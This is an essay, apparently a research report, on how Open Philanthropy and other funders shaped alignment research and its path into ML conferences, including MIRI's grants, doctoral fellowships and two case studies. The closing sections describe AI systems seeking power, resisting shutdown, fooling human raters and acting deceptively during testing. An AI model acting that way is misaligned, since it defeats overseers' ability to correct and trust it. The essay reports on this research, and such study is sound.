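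MIRI did not plan to change its publishing habits much either. Its staff told the forum critic that they expected to publish more at leading AI conferences, but saw no reason for a non-profit to recreate the pressure to publish found in universities. The critic replied that MIRI's value was hard to see without good papers and respect from others in the field, and bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable.

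### One favourable review in 2017

In October 2017, little more than a year after its first grant, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely for two reasons. It had made other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had by then written up.

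Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone can prove or disprove them. It both respects logical relations between statements and learns from patterns in which statements turn out to be true, two abilities that MIRI had studied separately in the preprints.

The reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, was interested in AI safety, had a reputation in machine learning as an outstanding researcher, and was also considered outstanding by at least one of the funder's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with all three qualifications who was as excited by MIRI's technical work. Most of its advisors remained sceptical, and it would not normally have made such a grant to a laboratory based on one review. Even so, it was now much more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

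The new grant is the clearest evidence that academic standing affected Open Philanthropy's funding, though the standing was the reviewer's rather than a journal's or conference's. In October 2016, MIRI was still submitting the logical induction paper to journals, and Open Philanthropy did not mention whether any had accepted it when explaining the grant. A favorable review from an expert it trusted was enough. One enthusiast among more than a dozen readers is thin support for research of this kind, and a group that keeps consulting experts will sometimes find one who agrees with it. However, the result grew out of two papers that earlier reviewers had found unremarkable, which gives some weight to MIRI's complaint that those reviewers had judged the steps in isolation.

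The grant did carry a financial condition. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the annual sum was half of a conservative budget estimate, and that MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would not depend on it too heavily.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

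In November 2018, MIRI adopted a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most new results would stay inside the organisation unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares gave several reasons in *2018 Update*. Half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and explaining them took time away from research. Researchers had also noticed that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to worry about whether an idea was safe to share.

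Soares worried that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of a discovery that makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster. It replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. He contrasted it with probability theory, which became part of the foundation of modern machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance whether MIRI's ideas would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, so he preferred to delay releasing them.

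MIRI lacked some of the incentives that might have pushed it towards conferences. Soares wrote that it was not trying to influence machine learning researchers, since many other safety groups already were. MIRI's new research involved building software to test its ideas, but it kept the technical details private. According to Soares, AI publishing also had no venue where a researcher could report having become a little less confused about a problem, which was the kind of progress MIRI valued.

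Soares expected the policy to make fundraising harder because donors would see less of the work, which was partly why MIRI had not adopted it earlier. By 2018, money was less of a constraint, so MIRI had less need to show its work to outsiders. It had raised about $5.8 million in 2017, helped by a surge of cryptocurrency donations, and Open Philanthropy had committed $1.25 million a year.

MIRI still published dozens of pieces in 2018, most of them forum posts, according to its *2018 in Review* (2019). Its main publication of the year was "Embedded Agency", an introduction to its research problems. But more of the research stayed private than Scott Garrabrant, its lead researcher on Agent Foundations, had expected, and he rated the public results below earlier predictions in three of five areas.

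### Larger grants after 2018

Open Philanthropy made another general grant in February 2019, three months after MIRI announced its policy. An increase that November brought the grant to $2,652,500 over two years, not counting the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the arguments for and against supporting MIRI much as before, and its account of the grant named no condition about publishing.

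In 2020 it went much further, and Open Philanthropy again reported that its basic view had not changed.

| Year | General support for MIRI | Period | Basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff judgement after the technical reviews |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Half of a conservative budget estimate |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
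| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |

About $10.4 million of this $14.6 million came after MIRI had stopped publishing by default. In 2018, Open Philanthropy supplied $1.4 million of the $5.1 million MIRI raised, or just over a quarter. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, more than the half that Open Philanthropy had earlier treated as its usual limit. About $1.5 million of the 2020 grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo. Other funders made up the difference, according to an update in MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

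Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI grew after 2018, which suggests that the funding did not depend on conference papers. The funder was not necessarily rewarding secrecy, because its budget for AI safety and its confidence in MIRI's staff could have grown for other reasons. Still, a group could stop seeking academic approval and keep its largest institutional supporter.

### Was MIRI an exception?

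Open Philanthropy knew MIRI much better than it would know an unknown professor or student applying for a grant. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, had published a critique of MIRI in 2012, and the two sides had publicly debated its strategy several times since. Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as part of the effective altruism community and closely aligned with its own values. It also credited MIRI with first drawing attention to alignment.

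The later grants also went through an unusual process. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a group of staff and trusted outside advisors who each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among some of the funder's largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy then averaged their proposals. The members read and discussed material from the organisations, but they already knew these groups well. The 2019 and 2020 grants are therefore weak evidence about how the funder treated people it knew only through their papers.

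The objection is less convincing for the earlier grants. Familiarity seems to have secured MIRI a hearing and some money, but four years of public debate and a long private acquaintance had not persuaded Open Philanthropy to give it the larger sum in 2016. A favourable opinion from a respected machine learning researcher helped to change Open Philanthropy's mind within about a year.

MIRI's history also let it do without conference papers. Open Philanthropy was willing to commission a dozen reviewers and have a program officer spend 100 hours on one organisation, but it could not do this for every applicant to its doctoral fellowships. For someone without MIRI's connections, a paper that conference reviewers had already accepted was a much easier way to show a funder that the work was competent.

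## Grants for doctoral students and university labs

MIRI kept its main funder while publishing little at conferences, but doctoral students in machine learning can rarely publish so little, because supervisors and future employers look for conference papers. Funding these students to study the dangers of AI will therefore probably produce conference papers even if the funder doesn't ask for them. Open Philanthropy began funding students for this purpose in 2018, and larger programmes for university labs followed from 2023.

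### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported doctoral students in AI and machine learning at universities in any country. Each year through the fifth year of the doctorate, fellows received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research, and tuition and fees, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020).

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated cost over five years | Fellows whose biographies mention alignment |
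|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | $1,245,000 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | $2,325,000 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | $2,300,000 | 1 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not given | $1,840,000 | 7 |

The last column counts fellows whose award biography contains some form of the word "align". Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's partner foundation, lists five fellows and $1.3 million for 2021, so one student may have dropped out. By Open Philanthropy's figures, the five classes cost about $8.7 million for 40 students in total, well below the general support that MIRI alone had received by 2020.

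Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) says fellows were selected for "academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning", and a wish to build their research around the broad effects that AI could have over the long run. The funder used the same wording for all five classes. The 2020 call invited students interested in "any research topic within AI", and fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out for themselves which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy hoped to influence them mainly by bringing them together with each other and with researchers who had similar interests, and planned gatherings once or twice a year for this purpose.

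The Open Phil AI Fellowship chose students for academic excellence, so it chose people who already published at machine learning conferences. Two of the seven fellows in 2018, Chris Maddison and Noam Brown, had won best paper awards at NeurIPS, then called NIPS. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) includes two winners of ICML's 2018 best paper award, Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz. If the fellowship changed anything about these students' work, it changed their topics, which would make them cases of machine learning researchers entering alignment rather than alignment researchers migrating to the conferences.

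Few of the first fellows were working on alignment when they won. Brown had helped to build Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker. Maddison studied methods of inference and optimisation, Jon Gauthier studied how people acquire and understand language, and Michael Janner studied flexible problem-solving in machines. The other three were closer to safety. Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots to learn without doing damage, Ruth Fong studied the internal representations of neural networks, and Aditi Raghunathan worked on systems that stay reliable under attack. Steinhardt had cited Raghunathan's early verification papers in the dispute over how to define safety research. Three of the seven worked on safety under a generous definition, and perhaps none did under Riedel and Deibel's test of motive. The biographies printed with the awards describe the students' early interests and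 are only a rough guide to their later papers.

In the 2022 class, by contrast, seven of the eleven fellows described their work in terms of alignment, although Open Philanthropy had not changed its criteria. Part of the change may be in vocabulary, since "alignment" had become a more respectable word. But several of these students had also become interested in alignment before they received the fellowship. Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner and Lauro Langosco had all worked at CHAI, the Berkeley centre, and Cassidy Laidlaw's supervisors included its founder, Stuart Russell. Langosco and Usman Anwar were students of David Krueger at Cambridge. The fellowship can hardly have steered these students towards a subject they had already chosen, though it may have let them spend more time on it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also funds work on AI risk, paid half the cost of five of the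 eleven fellowships.

A fellowship of 40 students could have made a visible difference while the field was tiny. If every fellow had published one safety paper a year at the three conferences, starting the year after the award, the first four classes would have produced 76 papers between 2019 and 2022, two-thirds of the 114 safety papers that the conferences accepted in those years. The fellows' biographies make that rate implausible. If a third of them had published at that rate, the total would have been about 25 papers, or roughly a fifth of those accepted. The same 25 papers would be only about 2.5% of the 999 in 2026.

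### Calls for proposals from university labs

The later programmes were larger and mostly paid for projects. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, ran the first with support from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), was open to American universities and non-profits. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, run jointly with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funded work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* followed in 2025. That year the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also opened a fund with companies, charities and other governments, and set out its rules in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. For 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, invited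 proposals on the science of trustworthy AI.

| Programme | Money | What applicants had to show | Request for publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | $20 million | A plan for validation "through simulation, prototyping, and integration" | Only after the award, in annual reports |
| OpenAI | $10 million | "No prior experience working on alignment is required" | None |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | "research plans, organizational structure, timeline, and budget" | None |
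| UK AISI | £27 million | "top 5 previous research outputs" | Yes, but patents, preprints and products also count |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $5 million or more per project | "relevant technical expertise" | None |

Several of these funders said they wanted newcomers. OpenAI wanted researchers who were "excited to work on alignment for the first time", and Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" its topics. Open Philanthropy also offered start-up money for new academic labs, including to people still looking for a faculty job. University offices helped publicize the grants. When Schmidt Sciences opened a second call in 2026, for work on detecting deception in AI models, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) sent it to the university's whole science faculty.

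Applicants new to alignment still had to be established researchers. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. Doctoral students could join a project but not lead one, unless the university employed them. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and supported 60, or about one in thirteen, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. With so few accepted, a strong list of earlier papers must have helped, even though patents and products were also acceptable.

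The calls also favoured research that conference reviewers know how to judge. NSF returned proposals unread if they lacked a section on validation, and it required experiments on a working system for grants of more than $800,000. Schmidt Sciences warned applicants against vague methods and asked for "concrete activities, experiments, analyses, and baselines", which is close to an ICML reviewer's checklist. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and said it would set a high bar for three of them, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. This was a marked change from the fellowship's open invitation, and a greater one from the funder's earlier support for MIRI. UK AISI was the exception, as it had no preference between theory and experiment.

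NSF also gave Open Philanthropy a standing system of academic review, which it had lacked with MIRI. Three to ten outside experts usually read each proposal, and NSF made the decisions, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the programme's planned budget, and academics chose which safety work to fund by the standards they apply to the rest of computer science.

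UK AISI does not expect to run a similar grant programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants. The Future of Life Institute is not accepting fellowship applications this autumn while it reconsiders its programme.

### Why funders seldom need to ask for papers

A professor who wins one of these grants typically spends much of it on people. Schmidt Sciences allows grantees to pay doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and earlier grantees have done so. The students need papers to graduate and find work, the postdocs need them for faculty posts, and the professor needs them for promotion and the next grant. If they all work in machine learning, most of their papers on the funder's chosen subject will go to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

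Grants to other professions should therefore have different results. One of the 60 Alignment Project grants went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who plan to apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. Economists build their careers on journal articles, so this team may well publish no conference papers, even though its grant has the same rules as the computer scientists' grants.

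Funders have more reason to ask for papers when they pay people outside academia. OpenAI's 2026 safety fellowship does not require academic credentials, but it expects each fellow to finish with a substantive output "such as a paper, benchmark, or dataset", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. University grants tend to have softer conditions. UK AISI accepts research papers, code, experiments and prototypes as evidence that a project is complete. Schmidt Sciences pays in yearly instalments that depend on "reported progress", according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Academics asked to report progress will usually point to papers, so even a condition that doesn't refer to papers can encourage more of them.

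Money can also change what academics call their work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", which in its narrowest technical sense means explaining a network's behaviour by identifying its internal causes. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, already had an interpretability community when a separate one formed around the newer term. The older community came to embrace the label too, until it could cover the whole field. Transformer quotes Saphra and Wiegreffe's dry account of the attraction: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

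The joke comes from two researchers with a stake in the subject, and they offer no figures. But it describes a plausible process in which researchers don't have to change where they publish. Students want to study a fashionable topic, grants are available for it, and a professor who already publishes on something similar adopts the new name. Saphra told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". The change of name could also affect the paper counts, since the 2026 classification kept explainability separate from safety. Some papers on interpretability, the largest safety topic, may describe work that would previously have been counted as explainability.

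### Papers that thank a funder

Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers in the same classification, or 5%. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grant-maker linked to effective altruism, comes next with 10, and the Future of Life Institute has eight. If philanthropy pushed alignment research into the conferences, nearly all of that push came from Open Philanthropy.

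The true number of papers with Open Philanthropy money behind them is certainly higher. The search covered only the first part of each paper's acknowledgments, and some authors leave out a funder. Money that passes through another organisation is harder to trace. A researcher whose salary comes from a non-profit may never mention its donors, and the training programme MATS also depends on such donors. The funder changed its name in late 2025, so the search may have missed some recent credits unless the compilers used both names. The count also includes only safety papers, and much of what the early fellows wrote was probably classed as general capabilities.

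These omissions would have to be enormous to make Open Philanthropy the main source of the growth. The search would have had to miss about nine in ten credits for Open Philanthropy to have helped fund half of the safety papers. Some of the 120 credits also overstate its role. NSF requires its grantees to acknowledge the programme's partners, and its sample wording names Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A paper written on an NSF grant could therefore be counted even though taxpayers paid most of the cost.

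An acknowledgment also doesn't prove that the paper depended on the grant. Imagine a professor with four students who each publish one ICML paper a year. If a new grant pays for a fifth student, it adds a paper. If it replaces another grant that is about to run out, the same four papers appear with a different funder in the acknowledgments. One of the four students might also switch from image recognition to detecting deception because of the grant. ICML would then have one more safety paper but the same total.

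Outright addition was probably the least common of these outcomes for the fellowship. Students good enough to beat 180 or 397 competitors could usually have found other support, and some already had it. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, told members of a mailing list for women in machine learning that students with existing funding were welcome to apply if the programme's mission and community appealed to them. The fellowship would mainly affect those students' choice of topic and colleagues. UK AISI asked applicants to its Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project, for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", but every applicant has a reason to promise that, and a funder has little means of checking.

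The large calls probably came too late to cause the surge in safety papers, whose number more than tripled in 2024. The first deadline for NSF's programme was in May 2023, and NSF aims to decide within six months, so its first awards, worth $10.9 million, would have reached universities around the end of that year. By then the deadline for ICLR 2024 had passed, and those for ICML and NeurIPS were only months away, which left little time to hire a student and finish a project. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the Alignment Project came later still. Only the fellowship was early enough, and it was too small to explain the surge. If the 25 fellows from the 2020 to 2022 classes had each published two additional safety papers in 2024, they would account for only 50 of that year's increase of 269. The large programmes may have helped to sustain the growth in 2025 and 2026, but many academics had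 already taken up the subject before they began.

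## Two forum arguments that became conference papers

Neither grants nor usable language models explain every alignment paper at the conferences. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved theorems about idealised agents that always make the best possible choice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) described how future AI systems could come to work against their developers. Alex Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when NeurIPS accepted his paper, and Richard Ngo worked at OpenAI when ICLR accepted his. Both had already published versions on a forum. Neither argument relied on new experiments with language models, so the papers help show how much the wish to persuade outsiders mattered.

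### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Alignment researchers have long worried that an AI system with almost any goal would resist shutdown and try to gain resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the idea became known as instrumental convergence. In 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and several other prominent researchers debated it in public. Sceptics thought the urge for power was a human trait that machines need not share. Turner tried to work out mathematically when instrumental convergence holds.

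Turner explained the idea with a toy example in a LessWrong post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019). An agent can take candy and keep it for ever, or it can wait. If it waits, it then chooses between chocolate and a hug, and keeps its choice for ever. Turner draws a random reward between 0 and 1 for each of these four states, including waiting. The rewards represent the agent's goal, so a new draw gives an agent with a different goal.

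An agent that cares only about its next step compares the reward for candy with the reward for waiting, and each is higher for half of the possible goals. A very patient agent can ignore the single step of waiting and compare the three states where it could end up, each of which is equally likely to have the highest reward. It can reach two of them only by waiting, so waiting is best for two thirds of the possible goals.

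Most agents fall between these extremes. Suppose a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, with γ between 0 and 1. Taking the candy is worth c/(1 − γ), where c is the reward for candy. Waiting is worth w + γm/(1 − γ), where w is the reward for waiting and m is the larger of the rewards for chocolate and the hug. Candy is better when c is greater than (1 − γ)w + γm. On average w is 1/2 and m is 2/3, so the right-hand side averages (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3. A number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 exceeds a given value with probability one minus that value, so candy is best with probability (3 − γ)/6. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), the first preprint of the paper, gives the same formula. The probability that waiting is best rises from 50% when γ is 0 to 65% when it is 0.9, and approaches two-thirds as γ approaches 1.

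Turner defined an agent's power in a given position as how well it could do from there, averaged over all the goals it might have. For a very patient agent, power is 1/2 after it takes the candy, since it can get only one random reward, and 2/3 after it waits, since it can take the better of two. In this example, waiting gives the agent more power and is also the best choice for most goals.

The general version does not need random draws. Any three rewards, such as 10, 5 and 1, can be assigned to candy, chocolate and the hug in six ways. Candy gets the 10 in two of them, and chocolate or the hug gets it in the other four. Turner and his co-authors proved the wider result by swapping rewards. Whenever candy is best, exchanging its reward with chocolate's gives a goal for which waiting is best. Each goal that favours candy has its own swapped partner, so goals that favour candy can't outnumber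 goals that favour waiting. The same reasoning applies whenever all the outcomes an agent could reach by one action match, one for one, some of the outcomes it could reach by another.

Shutdown fits this pattern because a machine that is off stays in one state, while a running machine can still reach many others. Staying on is therefore better for most goals. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the game's final screen, while a player who escapes could end up on any of thousands of others. This makes escape the better move under most ways of assigning rewards to the screens, even ones unrelated to the game's score.

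The conclusion depends on how the model represents an ending. In 2021, Daniel Filan, host of the alignment research podcast AXRP, asked Turner what would happen if every game of Pac-Man ended on the same "game over" screen. Turner answered that a perfectly patient agent would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. He agreed with Filan that such agents were a bad model of what to expect from a smart machine in that case.

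### From the first preprint to a NeurIPS spotlight

Turner published the first preprint and the LessWrong post in December 2019, as sole author. In the preprint, he wrote that the sceptics' positions were "contradicted by reasonable interpretations of our theorems". In the post, he at first stated without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if it earns as much reward as possible. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, pointed out that the claim was wrong and that he had misinterpreted one of his own results.

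Turner later gave an example on AXRP of why the claim fails. Suppose you could teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and could spend one extra step upgrading your ability to include that spot. The upgrade would give you slightly more power, but if you wanted to be almost anywhere else, you would do best to go there at once.

Turner corrected the post quickly, then spent several hundred hours over the following year extending the theorems and rewriting the paper. Shah and Andrew Critch, who had both criticised drafts, became co-authors. So did Logan Smith, who had written code to calculate power in small examples, and Turner's supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli. Turner published partial results on the forum while he worked. He later removed the proof sketches from one of these posts, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, because he thought the actual theorems would look different.

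In a comment under his LessWrong post, Turner wrote that an earlier version of the paper had received two extremely positive NeurIPS reviews and one very negative one. He thought the negative reviewer had found real shortcomings, which he said he had since fixed. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2021, almost two years after the first preprint, and made it a spotlight, a distinction for a small share of accepted papers.

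The abstract had become more careful by then. In 2019, Turner had written that optimal policies tend to seek power with respect to a "neutral class" of goals. In the published abstract, Turner and colleagues claimed only that certain symmetries in an environment are sufficient for this tendency. They also dropped the statement that the theorems contradicted the sceptics, and described the paper as an attempt to clarify the debate.

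The most important correction behind this restraint came from Kosoy and Shah rather than peer reviewers, before any conference accepted the work. The more searching criticism of the theory also came from the forum. In LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2019, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that Turner's model treats the whole world as a single undivided state. It therefore has no natural way to represent resources, or several agents competing for them, although resources are central to the original worry. Turner agreed, and said he always hoped for such reviews of his academic papers but seldom got them.

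### What Turner wanted from a conference

If forum readers gave Turner better criticism than he usually got from academics, feedback can't have been his main reason for submitting. On AXRP, he listed three benefits of his research on power. He wanted to understand exactly why an agent that maximises a goal would be dangerous, so that others could look for designs that avoid the problem. The work had also cleared up some of his confusion about earlier arguments, and he saw "some persuasion value" in papers that get into "more normal conferences". Only persuasion explains his choice of outlet, because he could have had the other two benefits on the Alignment Forum.

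Turner wanted to persuade sceptics such as LeCun. He thought other alignment researchers already broadly agreed with him. Under his LessWrong post, he wrote that he did not plan to circulate the arguments to "LeCun et al." until they had passed peer review. He wanted acceptance to lend credibility to the argument as well as to its author.

Turner's career probably mattered too. A NeurIPS spotlight is useful to a doctoral student, and few people would admit to that motive on a podcast. But he also had a more conventional thesis topic, a method for stopping agents from causing unwanted side effects, and had published a paper on it at a conference on AI, ethics and society in 2020. He told AXRP that he returned to the work on power every few months for about a year, making no progress on more general theorems until he had the right insight. A student who only needed another publication would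 more likely have extended the method that already worked. Career pressure may explain why Turner published at conferences, but it does less to explain why he put so much work into this paper.

When Filan asked whether the work had changed anyone's beliefs, Turner guessed that a handful of people had shifted their views significantly and that no one had completely converted.

### Would people cite the theorem as proof?

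In mid-2021, while the paper was awaiting a decision, an Alignment Forum commenter who had spent more than 40 hours on it warned against using it for outreach, even if NeurIPS or ICML accepted it. The commenter feared that people would cite it as formal proof of a core alignment argument, and thought that someone had already drawn too strong a conclusion from an earlier version. The paper's claims rested on about 19 non-trivial definitions, and the authors had not given a simple description of the environments to which the main result applied.

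One of the commenter's examples was a Pac-Man game in which at least one ghost moves at random, so no strategy can guarantee that the player will finish on a particular screen. Being caught now leads to one certain ending, while escaping leads only to a spread of possible endings. Because these don't match one for one, the swap that supports the theorem can't be made. Turner had no quick solution, and he and his co-authors acknowledged in a later preprint that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet. They still expected the main conclusions to hold more widely, though they had not proved it.

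Turner replied that the warning had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He thought that by 2021 he had hedged its claims more carefully than most work he could recall. The paper includes a caution that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and Turner told AXRP that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk. He and the commenter thus agreed on what the theorems established but disagreed about whether readers would remember the theorems' conditions.

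There is some evidence that the commenter was right to worry. In 2022 NeurIPS accepted a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Its abstract summarizes the earlier result as showing that "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power" in fully observable environments, where the agent can see everything, but it omits the requirement for symmetry. Since even the sequel's summary left this out within a year, other people were likely to forget it too.

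Another forum reader pointed out that the tendency to keep options open, which Turner had presented as a danger, could also be described as a tendency to avoid irreversible changes. The reader suspected that many people would then have found the same mathematics reassuring. Turner answered that agents keep their options only until they use them to get what they want. The reader was not fully convinced, and suggested an environment with one reversible path, which would probably be the most popular choice. Theorems of this kind are less persuasive than they look if people with opposite views can both find support in them.

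The sequel drops the least realistic assumption, that the agent always makes the best possible choice. It assumes instead that the agent is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. Exchanging the rewards of two outcomes then also exchanges how readily the agent pursues them. An agent that considers a few random plans and picks the best of them would qualify. The sequel therefore covers a wide range of decision-makers, some far from optimal, and applies its argument to systems that learn to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

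By May 2023, Turner had come to doubt the premise of the original paper, and he added a note to the top of his 2019 post calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The theorems treat reward as something the agent is trying to obtain. In practice, reward is a signal that developers use during training to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others, and the finished system need not seek it. Knowing which actions would earn the most reward may therefore be of little help in predicting what a trained system will do. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings has no such note, so the sceptics for whom Turner wrote the paper are less likely than readers of the forum post to learn that he changed his mind.

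### An argument rewritten for machine learning researchers

Ngo (2022) wrote *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* as a concise introduction "for people familiar with machine learning". He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 August 2022 and released it as a preprint the same month. He borrowed the framing from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had described how a company might train a powerful system and what could go wrong at each stage. Lawrence Chan of Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford later joined him as co-authors.

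The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. It assumes that developers build AGI much as they build chatbots, by first training it on large amounts of data and then reinforcing behaviour that people rate highly. The later, fuller version of the preprint *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes three problems that could follow.

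People who rate a system's behaviour sometimes reward behaviour that only looks good. In one well-known experiment, researchers tried to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made the raters believe it had succeeded. A system that also understood how its developers were training it, and what they could see, might exploit their mistakes only where they were unlikely to notice. Penalising the cases they caught would then teach it to exploit their mistakes more subtly.

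A system could also learn a goal that fits its training but not the wider world. Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained an agent to open boxes, each of which required a key. During training there were more boxes than keys. When there were more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys long after it had enough to open every box. Finally, a capable system with a wrong goal might seek resources and avoid shutdown, for the reasons Turner had tried to formalise, and hide this during testing.

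Little of this was new to alignment researchers, but Ngo and his co-authors tied each step to results that machine learning researchers already accepted. They complained that earlier accounts of alignment had either used abstract concepts from older AI or discussed deep learning informally, "with little engagement with the deep learning literature". One of the examples they cited was a 2020 piece by Ngo himself.

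The claims also became more cautious, as the abstracts show.

| Version | Authors | What future systems would do | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint, August 2022 | Ngo | "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals | Potentially catastrophic consequences |
| Later preprint | Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | "could learn to pursue" such goals | Irreversible loss of human control |
| ICLR paper, 2024 | The same three | "could learn to act deceptively", seek power | Systems that are hard to align and may falsely appear aligned |
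| Latest preprint, May 2025 | The same three | "could learn to pursue" goals in conflict with human interests | Irreversible loss of human control |

The first preprint to list all three authors already has "could" in place of "will likely", so that change may owe more to Chan and Mindermann than to ICLR's reviewers. Two other changes look more like concessions to a conference. In the abstract that ICLR published, Ngo and colleagues call the work a "position paper" about "hypothetical AGI systems", so readers would not expect experiments. They also don't mention people losing control of the world, a point that is in the abstract of the latest preprint, which no conference had to approve. They could have cut it for length, but the contrast suggests they thought a conference audience would be less receptive to it.

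The preprint also briefly defends "pre-formal conjectures", its term for claims about things that nobody has yet observed clearly or defined mathematically. It gives three reasons for making such claims before the danger arrives: nobody can verify how a neural network will behave by inspecting it, new abilities can appear with little warning, and progress is fast. This defence answers the objection that a conference reviewer would be most likely to raise, though few regular readers of the Alignment Forum would have needed it.

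By the end, the argument included some experimental evidence. Ngo and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions about its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly. Other researchers had earlier tried the same questions on weaker models, with inconclusive results. Better models had made a small part of the case testable, but most of it still rested on reasoning and other people's findings.

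Credentials are a weak explanation for Ngo's part in the paper, since he already had a job at OpenAI when it came out. They may have mattered more to his co-authors, who worked at universities. Persuasion would explain why someone with a secure job wrote a survey of the problem, but the paper's date fits that explanation less well. Safety papers were already multiplying at the conferences when ICLR published this one in 2024, so most of their authors must have taken up the subject before then, though some could have read the preprint.

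### How conference authors rated safety readings

A small pilot study from 2022 suggests that Ngo's decision to rewrite the argument for this audience was sensible. Its organisers randomly picked researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021 and gave them eight introductions to AI safety, some of which were talks. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative they found it.

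The participants preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who had reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, came first on all three questions. Participants liked a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the risk from power-seeking AI, the subject of Turner's theorems, least and found it least informative, and it came near the bottom on agreement. An essay by Cotra, which covered similar ground to the report from which Ngo took his framing, also did poorly overall. The organisers noted that people in the effective altruism community tended to like the pieces by Cotra and Carlsmith, and concluded that material that worked for insiders might not work for machine learning researchers.

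Participants often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk. The organisers recommended writing more published technical papers that people could forward to researchers. The study did not test Turner's paper or Ngo's. Turner's met the demand for rigour but offered no evidence about real systems, while Ngo's cited a good deal of evidence but remained speculative.

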